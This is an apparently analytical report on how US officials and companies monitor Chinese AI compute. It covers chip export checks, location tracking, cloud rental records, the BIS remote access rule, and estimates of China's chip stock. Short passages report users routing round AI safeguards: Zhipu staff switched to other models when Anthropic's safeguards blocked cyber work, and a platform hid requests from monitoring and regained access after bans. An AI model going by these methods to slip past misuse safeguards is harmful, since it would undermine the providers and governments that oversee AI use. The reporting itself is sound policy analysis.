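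In October 2022 BIS toughened its response to refused checks. A company that it cannot check goes on the Unverified List, which makes exports to it harder. If the host government still blocks the check after 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List, and suppliers then need a licence that BIS often refuses. The first companies added to the Unverified List after the change included YMTC, one of China's main memory-chip makers (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Adds 31 Including YMTC to Unverified List*, 2022). Kurland said BIS completed more than 130 checks in China over the following year.

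This is some of the best evidence that trade gives a government visibility. China let inspectors in when its companies would otherwise have lost access to American goods, and that pressure weakens if the companies stop needing those goods. But the checks reveal little about AI. An officer rates each check favourable, unfavourable or unverified, and unverified can simply mean that nobody could find the goods. A favourable rating means that the buyer has kept to the rules, but it does not show how good the buyer's models are.

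### Locating chips after delivery

Location checks would replace some of these visits. Software on the chip's server exchanges messages with computers in known places and times the replies. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a message and its reply take ten milliseconds in total, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. Timings from several computers narrow the area further. A secret key built into the chip can show that the messages came from that chip.

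Early versions of these location checks are accurate to a few hundred miles, according to Tang and Tran. They think that would be enough to identify chips that have stopped reporting or turned up in the wrong country, but it could cause mistakes near borders. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong are just across the border from Shenzhen, one of mainland China's main technology centres, so a check that coarse could not show whether they had crossed it.

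Nvidia's version is Fleet Intelligence, a program that customers install on their servers. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as neoclouds, to install it. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the program covers more than 100,000 chips so far and that Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery.

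TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that Fleet Intelligence collects data from the servers and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. The program works with the H200's generation of chips, but cryptographic proof that a chip is genuine is available only for the two later generations, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China.

Congress may soon make some form of tracking compulsory. A House committee passed the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). That version did not require companies to build trackers or remote shutdown into their chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways to comply: site inspections, company statements, or signals from the chip itself.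 The Commerce Department would have up to a year to introduce the requirement.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be random. An operator who knows the date can move chips before the inspectors arrive. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, also thinks a year is too long to wait.

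The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. On 3 December Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet voted on the latest one.

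Beijing objected to tracking well before any American law required it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, citing calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. State media then called the H20 unsafe, and James reports that China barred state-funded data centres from using foreign AI chips. If Washington makes location checks a condition of sale, Beijing may respond by buying fewer chips, and the checks would cover fewer of the chips China uses.

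### When the seller does not know the customer

Even a manufacturer may know little about its customers, as TSMC's experience shows. US rules have in effect barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei since 2020. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a TSMC-made die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied doing any business with Huawei, and BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

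Analysts later estimated that about 3 million dies had reached Huawei in this way, enough for up to 1.5 million of its two-die processors. That is more than seven times the most that BIS expected Huawei to make in 2025. TSMC had the complete design and made every die, so it knew far more about the product than a distributor knows about a server. Yet it did not know, or did not establish, who the dies were for. Outsiders found out only by taking apart a finished product.

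BIS has since put more of the burden on manufacturers. A January 2025 rule required them to presume that advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless there is good evidence otherwise. BIS's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), leaves designers in countries that need a licence for such chips fewer ways to overcome that presumption. It also requires manufacturers, as well as exporters, to check whether their customers have Chinese owners.

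The second case, Megaspeed, is unresolved. The Singapore data-centre company emerged in 2023 as an offshore unit of a Chinese gaming and cloud firm, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. In October 2025 the New York Times reported that Megaspeed had spent about $2 billion on Nvidia chips. C4ADS, a non-profit research group, has linked it to $4.6 billion in hardware purchases. American investigators suspect that some of the chips went to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the US authorities have disclosed no charges against it.

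According to an American statement of 16 November 2026, summarised in Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*, the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS officers inspected the company together with Singapore police. HeadTopics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches* reports that Singapore's own investigation continues, although police found too little evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had made false declarations about server purchases.

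On this account, the government's monitoring first raised suspicion, and Nvidia's records were used later as evidence. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said the company had studied all of Megaspeed's installations of its chips and "counted every one", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Even if that is right, a count shows only that the chips were there on the day, and a company can pass a count while Chinese customers use its chips over the internet.

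Nvidia has since been looking more closely at its customers. *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* (Morales) describes reports that the company sent inspectors to customers in Asia and cut its list of approved buyers. Sellers can evidently learn more about their customers than they used to, but they have mostly done so under pressure from governments.

### Western computers in the Soviet Union

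Monitoring a rival through its purchases has a Cold War precedent. In the 1970s American and British companies sold computers to the Soviet Union under licences, sometimes with safeguards. The US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, reviewed this trade in its 1979 report *Technology and East-West Trade*. The strictest safeguards let the supplier's engineers visit or work at the site and inspect records of the computer's use.

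The British company ICL sold two large computers to a physics institute at Serpukhov, south of Moscow, in the early 1970s. The United States, which could block such sales through the Western allies' export control committee, agreed only after the Soviet side accepted safeguards against military use. Such safeguards could show whether a computer was still in place, how busy it was and whether its work roughly matched its declared purpose. They were less useful for determining what a calculation was for, because a usage log records how long a program ran, and a physics problem can look much like a weapons problem. In 1977 the Carter administration refused to let Control Data, an American manufacturer, sell its much more powerful Cyber 76 to a Soviet weather centre because the machine had military potential.

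A bigger gap appeared at the Kama River truck plant, where IBM computers stayed in the factory and helped to run production, as declared. American officials later said that trucks from the plant had carried Soviet troops into Afghanistan in December 1979. Inspectors could have verified everything about the computers and still missed this. After the invasion, President Carter suspended licences for advanced technology and blocked spare parts for the Kama River machines, which weakened the contact that any monitoring depended on.

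The safeguards also provided little information about computers the Soviet Union built itself. Its Ryad series copied the design of IBM machines without IBM's help, and Western engineers had no right to visit the military sites where such computers might be in use.

AI chips are in some ways harder to track than those computers. A 1970s mainframe was a single large machine that often needed the maker's engineers on site to keep it running. A data centre today holds thousands of identical chips, and its own staff can replace a faulty server. Nvidia's work with DeepSeek was closer to the old arrangement and gave Nvidia similar technical knowledge, but Nvidia was helping a customer and had no duty to report to Washington.

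Usage records would reveal more today, because training a frontier model occupies thousands of chips for weeks. That would stand out in a log far more clearly than a weapons calculation on a shared mainframe. Chips can also transmit data on their own operation, as Fleet Intelligence shows. If a Chinese buyer handed over usage records, Washington could learn roughly when the buyer was training a large model and how much compute it used.

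China has less reason than the Soviet Union had to accept those terms. The Soviet institutes wanted machines that their own industry could not match, while Chinese companies can get at least some of their compute from Huawei. Beijing has also already restricted American chips, partly out of suspicion.

Even full records would not show how the buyer's products are later used, which was also the problem with the Kama River trucks. A Chinese army unit can download DeepSeek's published weights and run them on any suitable computer, and the chips that trained the model would hold no record of it.

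## What a seller of model access or rented computing learns about the user

A company that rents out chips, or answers requests with its own model, keeps the hardware, and every job leaves a record on its systems. These records build up while the customer stays, and some show what the customer is working on. A chip seller learns little after delivery because the buyer runs the chip where the seller can't see it.

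The records that sellers keep about their users belong to private companies, so a government sees them only if a company volunteers them or if a law, licence or investigation compels the company to hand them over.

### Rented computing

A cloud company bills for what its customers use, so it has to know who is paying, how many chips they rent and for how long. If it runs the building, it also knows how much power the chips draw. Oracle, an American cloud company, reportedly agreed to lease 100,000 chips to Tencent for five years, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. A provider with a contract like that knows more about a Chinese company's future computing than most outsiders could work out.

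Some of this information becomes public. DayOne, which runs the two largest data centres with likely Chinese tenants in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from "a global technology company with a leading short-form video platform". ChinaTalk thinks this is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

The provider usually cannot see which model a customer is training, because large customers install their own software on the rented machines, and contracts and security measures generally prevent the provider's staff from accessing it. The provider can still make a reasonable guess at the type of work from how busy the chips are, though this does not show how good the model is. A big training run keeps its chips busy day and night, while demand for a public chatbot rises and falls with its users' waking hours.

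A provider may know things that outsiders have to infer. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, concluded that six leading models from four Chinese developers show signs of having used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are one generation newer than the H200. Chinese developers can only rent or smuggle those chips. If they rented them, the provider would have known from its own invoices.

Subletting makes the customer's identity less certain. Megaspeed, the Singapore company that American officials are investigating, once planned to rent 68.4 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia from Bridge Data Centres. Bridge would have known Megaspeed's name and power use, but not necessarily whose programs were running.

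Until November 2026 BIS did not treat renting out computing as an export, so it did not routinely receive any of this information.

### Accounts with an AI company

An AI company can normally read a user's requests and the model's replies. It also has the account's registration and payment details, apparent location and pattern of use. But it is often less sure who the user is. OpenAI and Anthropic do not allow access from China, so people there connect through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, or through resellers that open accounts under false names.

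In February 2026 OpenAI reported that a Chinese law-enforcement official had used ChatGPT as a kind of diary. The entries described a campaign to intimidate Chinese dissidents abroad that appeared to involve hundreds of operators and thousands of fake accounts (Lyngaas, 2026, *OpenAI uncovers global Chinese intimidation operation through one official's use of ChatGPT*). OpenAI's investigators matched some entries to real events, such as false rumours in 2023 that a dissident had died. The official also asked for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but hashtags attacking her appeared on a Japanese artists' forum as she took office.

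The operators produced much of the campaign's material with other tools. OpenAI learned so much about the campaign because one participant kept notes in ChatGPT, and a more careful official would have revealed far less.

OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covers two more groups of accounts, which produced posts and cartoons about American data centres and tariffs. OpenAI thinks the people behind the data-centre posts worked for a private Chinese technology firm whose clients included provincial governments. The other group asked ChatGPT to outline a system that would monitor online opinion and automatically collect "harmful" material from "key persons", according to CNA's *China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to help create fake Facebook personas, avoid detection*. OpenAI could not say who ran that group. The Chinese embassy in Washington said it was not familiar with the research and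 firmly opposed what it called groundless attacks on China, according to HNGN's *China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to inflame U.S. tech debates, OpenAI says* (2026).

These cases are evidence of how Chinese officials and their contractors use AI, which chip counts and benchmarks cannot show. But OpenAI chose which cases to publish, so they are weak evidence of how common such uses are. Somebody asked for a monitoring system, but that doesn't establish that anybody built one.

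Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a broader search, covering 30 days of activity associated with state institutions in adversary countries. The search found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic argues that AI companies will increasingly see things in their logs that governments cannot. But the report also describes a research platform that hid its users' requests by sending them through a service that stored no content, and whose operator regained access within days of a ban.

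### Catching distillation

American companies have learned most about Chinese AI developers by investigating distillation. The companies look for groups of accounts that run around the clock, use their full allowance as soon as they open, or coordinate their activity. They then use technical and account details to connect the group to an organisation.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000 (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries*, 2026).

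The September report accused seven Chinese developers and gave much larger numbers for five of them:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says the developer was doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | Collecting reasoning data for three versions of its Qwen model |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | Forwarding its own customers' requests and saving the replies |
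| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | Forwarding requests from customers who used certain coding tools |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | Cleaning training data for its GLM models |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | Replaying its customers' sessions to produce training data |

The other two were SenseTime, which bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax, which Anthropic says set up a reseller through a shell company.

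DeepSeek's total for two weeks in July was about 80 times what Anthropic had attributed to it in February. DeepSeek may have greatly increased its use of Claude, or Anthropic may have become better at recognising it. If better recognition explains most of the increase, the February figure was a serious undercount, and the September figures could be too low as well.

The logs also showed what these developers were trying to improve. Alibaba used Claude in research on the design of its models and to build the environments in which they learn by trial and error. SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs. Zhipu concentrated on cyber skills before releasing its GLM 5.3 model. When the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model hindered this work, Zhipu employees switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. The logs were an early sign of a real strength, as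 the US standards agency NIST has since identified a Zhipu model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, according to the House Homeland Security Committee.

Anthropic also learned some things by accident. According to its report, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days. One came from a user with probable links to the Chinese military, who wanted to analyse one person's movements using hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. An employee of a Chinese technology company submitted documents with the full specifications and goals of its flagship AI programme, believing that DeepSeek was reading them. A foreign intelligence service would normally have to work hard to get such material. Now that Anthropic has published this, both developers have a strong reason to stop forwarding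 requests.

A seller cannot tell from its logs how much the collected data improved the finished models. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot check its logs. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the gains in its Kimi K3 model and credits changes to the model's architecture.

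OpenAI has made a similar accusation against Moonshot. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, dated 30 September, describes an attempt to extract the hidden reasoning of the company's models that began in the first week of July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that activity peaked on 24 and 25 July, with 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users. OpenAI later found over 15,000 users sending similar prompts, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI*. OpenAI linked a core group to Moonshot but was not sure that all the users belonged to one operation.

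Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so the requests at the peak cannot have helped to train that version. They are better evidence of what Moonshot may have been preparing next.

### Passing it to the government

Anthropic says it shares what it finds with the authorities where appropriate. OpenAI sent its July findings to government information-sharing channels and to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on AI safety.

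The fullest public account of what the US government knows about distillation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory issued in September by the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad). The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process, from American models since at least late 2024. They call distillation the core of the companies' strategy and believe the Chinese government probably knew about it.

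The agencies also use this evidence to argue that DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million is misleading, because it leaves out the cost of data taken from American models. The figure could be accurate for chip time and still give a poor idea of what it would take to build the model from scratch.

The government apparently had information beyond Anthropic's report. The agencies name StepFun, which is not among the seven developers Anthropic accused, and they list models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as well as Claude. Some of the information was recent. The agencies say Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

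The advisory is less reliable on dates. It lists American models that it says DeepSeek drew on between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period and well after DeepSeek first released R1 and V3. DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, so the agencies may have meant later versions, but the period they give would still end too early. They do not say how they matched the American models to the Chinese ones.

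Chinese developers spread their requests over many providers so that no single company sees the whole operation. The agencies therefore urge model companies, cloud platforms and resellers to compare what they find. The agencies also suggest that providers quietly give suspected distillers worse answers or a weaker model. A provider that does this can keep watching the account, whereas a ban often just moves the activity elsewhere. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly shifted its traffic to another.

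On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House committees released a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The House Select Committee on China announced it in *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). Some of the report's recommendations concern sharing threat information and strengthening defences. The committees drew on classified briefings, talks with leading AI developers and documents from companies including Airbnb and DoorDash.

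Researchers have found that American businesses already use Chinese models widely, but much of this use is hard to track. A company can download an open-weight model, rename it and run it on its own computers, so no provider has a log of its use.

### The remote access rule

The agencies recommend sharing evidence of distillation, while rented computing is subject to a mandatory BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 750 H100s' worth of computing. That limit is less than a hundredth of the number of chips in Tencent's reported lease from Oracle.

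Users cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work between sites or renting through an intermediary, because the rule counts linked data centres together and covers indirect access. The rule can also apply when a data centre uses its chips to train or supply models for a Chinese company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

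The rule applies to suppliers with "knowledge" of such use, which under American export law includes being aware that it is highly likely. A supplier therefore cannot protect itself by skipping KYC checks. ChinaTalk says BIS treats any data centre that will not answer KYC questions as potentially in violation.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gets some information directly. Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence regardless of who uses them, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States and the exporter reports the shipments monthly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that a separate requirement applies to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

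The rule has two notable gaps:

- It does not cover commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose the next video on a social-media platform. The Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) notes that this exclusion comes with reporting duties and does not extend to systems that include generative models. The same chips can do both kinds of work, so BIS would need detailed usage records to confirm what a company like ByteDance was running.
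- It does not cover data centres inside the United States, although ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. A Chinese company could for now rent chips in Virginia, where American officials would find it much easier to get the provider's records than in Johor.

Data centres that already rent more than the limit to Chinese companies must obtain permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. BIS will decide case by case and has not stated what factors it will consider. It expects about 100 more licence applications a year.

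Host governments may also learn more. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

### Staying, hiding or going home

Some companies changed their plans before the rule took effect. Oracle cancelled the Tencent lease in early November after American officials raised concerns. After the rule, Nvidia decided to make foreign rental companies install Fleet Intelligence, which will add to the information Nvidia itself collects. Alibaba had already tried to get chips for its own data centres. It and ByteDance applied to use 1.12 million H200s in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to a House disclosure on 19 November, but BIS returned the applications without acting on them.

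Those applications told officials how much computing two Chinese companies wanted and where they planned to put it. Before the new rule, rental companies knew which Chinese developers were their customers but had no general duty to tell BIS. If they apply for licences under the rule, BIS will learn who those customers are and how much computing they want.

Chinese developers may respond by leaving foreign providers. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's computing power. A developer that moves its training to Huawei chips in China no longer appears in any foreign provider's records. Paul Triolo, the consultant who argues that selling preserves visibility, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more than other Chinese developers on overseas data centres with Nvidia chips. Zhipu and DeepSeek, which have been working with Huawei, may therefore leave first,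 while Moonshot and Alibaba would have more reason to accept American conditions.

Moving entirely off overseas computing would slow Chinese AI developers for now. Sources told Reuters that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, planned for November, was behind schedule, and one said the new restrictions could delay it until 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot said that without any overseas computing, its major releases could come more than a year apart instead of roughly every six months. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the gap with leading American models to widen at first, but thinks the change could make China's AI industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions later.

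Other developers may stay abroad and use an intermediary to hide their identity, which would leave officials with misleading records. The Commerce and Justice departments have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, and similar companies could rent chips for Chinese customers in future.

How much BIS learns from providers' reports depends largely on how many licences it grants. If it approves some with conditions, providers will have a reason to report accurately and Chinese tenants will have a reason to accept the reporting. If it refuses nearly all, few lawful tenants will be left to report on. Companies that saw BIS return the applications for 1.12 million H200s without a decision have little reason to describe their plans to it again.

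## Estimating a country's compute without sales records

Chip sellers and cloud companies publish only fragments of their records, so outsiders must estimate how much compute China has. They can add up the chips that Chinese companies have obtained, or look at how much AI work those companies do and calculate how many chips it would take. The newsletter ChinaTalk used both methods in April 2026. Two of its writers worked separately, compared results only at the end, and both reached the equivalent of about 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips. That was about 14% of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents that leading chip designers had produced worldwide.

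### Adding up the chips

In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria counts chips from four sources and gives each a range that he is 90% confident contains the true number.

| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | Range (H100e) | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 175,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | 1,151,500 |
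| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | 540,000 |
| Foreign chips rented over the internet | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 3 million |

Legal imports are the firmest number because Nvidia and AMD are listed companies, and their filings give a good idea of what they sold to China. Zakaria multiplies the number of chips of each type by the type's speed relative to an H100:

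| Chip | Chips sold to China | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI250X | 3,000 | 600 |
| AMD MI308X | 32,500 | 21,500 |

The A100 figure is the weakest of these because Nvidia sold that chip worldwide before the controls, so Zakaria had to guess China's share. Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 for China.

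Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) that Chinese companies made, and Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head comes next with about 70,000. Company reports give a fair idea of how many chips these firms shipped, but the conversion from Huawei chips to H100s is less clear.

Rented computing and smuggling together account for more than three-quarters of the combined width of the ranges. Rentals have the wider range, but smuggling could raise the total more, because its upper limit is 893,000 H100e above the central estimate, compared with 774,000 for rentals.

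The range for the total runs from the sum of the four low figures to the sum of the four high ones, which would be right if the errors all went the same way. If the errors were independent, some would cancel, and a rough calculation gives a narrower range of 2.2 to 4.0 million. But this calculation assumes that the four ranges are sound, and Zakaria is confident only that his total is correct to within an order of magnitude.

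The rental estimate starts from known projects, the largest of which is a ByteDance cluster that Oracle runs in Johor. Zakaria assigns each project a range of possible sizes, which is narrow where someone has published its chip count. He then applies a multiplier to account for undiscovered rentals, but there is little evidence for how large it should be. He asked the four biggest American cloud companies what share of their computing serves Chinese firms, and none would tell him.

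*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a 2026 post, estimates China's rentals by subtracting American laboratories' share from the total amount of rented computing. It puts China's share between 670,000 and 9 million H100e, with the low end more likely if press reports are accurate. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, BIS was still mapping these rentals in August.

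Most of what analysts know about Chinese companies renting chips concerns Southeast Asia. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), these companies probably rent chips inside the United States as well, but there is much less information about this. The paper suggests that they prefer other countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home.

### Simulating the smuggling trade

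Smugglers leave few records, so analysts use Monte Carlo simulations. The analyst chooses a range of plausible values for each unknown, such as the number of black-market sellers. A computer draws a value from each range at random, calculates the total and repeats this many times (200,000 in Zakaria's case). The results show how much the unknowns could change the total, but they are only as reliable as the ranges the analyst chose.

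CNAS (2025) used a simulation to estimate how many chips were smuggled into China in 2024, and describes the result as an extrapolation from known cases. The simulation mainly multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. The median estimate was about 140,000 chips, with a 90% range of 17,500 to 780,000. At the median, smuggling supplied about 10% of the training compute that China acquired that year, but the share could have been anywhere from 1% to 40%.

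Zakaria counted the 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100e. This is probably too high, because about a third of the chips in the CNAS model were older A100s, which would bring the total down to about 103,000 H100e. For 2025 he ran his own simulation, which gave a median of 312,000 H100e and a range of 176,000 to 565,000. The median had been 240,000 until American prosecutors accused Supermicro employees of diverting servers worth about $2.5 billion, a single case that raised the estimate by 30%.

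Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the same trade from both ends. At the export end, it lists the cases in which prosecutors or journalists allege that chips went missing. The chips in these cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100e by the end of 2025, about nine-tenths of it from the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases.

The estimates for the two big cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, are uncertain. Prosecutors state explicitly that $510 million worth of Supermicro servers reached China, and Epoch infers from other passages of the indictment that at least half of the $2.5 billion did. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 chips, and Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch lists the other 50,000 as possibly diverted, but allows that it is possible none were.

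Epoch then has to guess what fraction of all smuggling these cases represent. Based on how often authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud, it estimates about 25%, but possibly anywhere from 10% to 80%. This guess affects the total more than any single case does. If 200,000 H100e from the known cases reached China, the total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 2 million at 10%.

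At the Chinese end, Epoch multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year, as CNAS did. Reporters can find the sellers because selling these chips is legal inside China and sellers need customers. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. Epoch estimates that one seller handles between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and it assumes that about four-fifths of smuggled chips pass through such sellers.

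Estimating from the export end gives a median of 530,000 H100e by the end of 2025, and estimating from the Chinese end gives 700,000. Epoch combines the two into an estimate of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This range is narrower than either separate range because Epoch averages random draws from both, which lets their errors offset each other. But the errors are less independent than this method assumes, because both estimates rely on investigative reporting and several smugglers appear in both lists of cases.

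The overlap between the estimates from Epoch, ChinaTalk and CNAS is also weak confirmation, because Zakaria's 2024 figure is the CNAS figure and Epoch adapted its model of the Chinese market from CNAS.

Shipments that investigators can trace directly are tiny compared with Epoch's median estimate, which would be worth about $12 billion at the prices in the Supermicro case. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research group C4ADS, traced chips through Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, C4ADS found 56 chips worth $1.7 million in purchases by Chinese research institutions over about six months, and $13.4 million of chips that passed through countries such as Vietnam and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025. C4ADS counted only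 chips named in documents, and careful smugglers would avoid naming them. The records can therefore prove that the trade exists and show its routes, but estimates of its size come almost entirely from the simulations.

### Working backward from use

The other half of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Nick Corvino, starts from what Chinese AI does. The calculation has four steps:

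1. Serving every user in China and abroad keeps about 237,000 H100e busy around the clock.
2. Chips that serve users are busy only about 55% of the time, because demand falls at night and operators keep some capacity spare. Serving users therefore takes about 431,000.
3. Training takes another 128,000 or so, which brings the total to about 558,000.
4. Only about 20% of China's whole stock is in use at any time, so the stock must be about 2.8 million.

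Corvino estimates each kind of use separately. The largest, at about 50,000 H100e, is by businesses that build AI into their own software. He started from OpenAI's published figures on its heaviest business customers, added a guess for other American companies, and assumed that Chinese businesses use about 40% as much. He allows 45,000 for surveillance, military and industrial systems, and says he trusts this number least, since military use leaves almost no public trace.

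Corvino's figures for casual and business use are hard to reconcile. He estimates that 300 million casual users, at 1,000 tokens a day each, need about 1,000 H100e. At the rate he uses for businesses, 0.8 million tokens per H100e per hour, they would need nearly 16,000. Lighter models for casual users may explain some of the difference. After the later steps of his calculation, the extra 15,000 H100e would add about 130,000 to the national total.

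For training, he starts with the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model. He raises this by half because he thinks Chinese developers have reasons to understate their compute, scales it to about 20 companies and state bodies, and adds failed runs and experiments. This gives 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training chips run for four months of the year at 80% of capacity, each provides 2,336 hours, so the work needs about 128,000 of them.

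The fourth step affects the estimate far more than the other three. If 30% of the stock were in use, China would have 1.9 million H100e, and if 10% were, it would have 5.6 million. Near the central estimate, a change of one percentage point in this share moves the total by about 140,000 H100e.

This step also looks inconsistent. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all Chinese chips working at a given moment, but he applies it to the 558,000, which includes chips that are idle at night or between training runs. The chips working at a given moment would be the 237,000 serving users and about 34,000 doing training, averaged over the year. If those are 20% of the stock, China has about 1.4 million H100e, half the published figure. The published figure is correct only if 20% is instead the share of chips in regular service.

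The agreement between the two halves of the estimate is weaker confirmation than it looks. Their ranges, 1.8 to 4.8 million and 1.9 to 5.6 million, are so wide that the central figures could easily have differed by a million. The two halves may also share a source. Corvino took his 20% from conversations with experts and from published discussion, and anyone who estimates that a fifth of China's chips are busy must already have some idea of how many there are. If the experts got that idea from the same reports of imports and smuggling that Zakaria used, the calculation partly returns the number they started with.

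Rented chips cause another problem. They make up more than a third of Zakaria's total, and a company that pays for chips by the month is unlikely to leave four-fifths of them idle. The 20% figure might be about right for state-owned data centres in China but much too low for Johor. Corvino acknowledges that he and Zakaria could both be wrong in ways that cancel out.

### Building Huawei's output from its parts

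Huawei does not publish how many of its Ascend AI processors it makes. Analysts estimate the number from the supply of the two main components: the dies that do the calculations, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the dies and feed them data.

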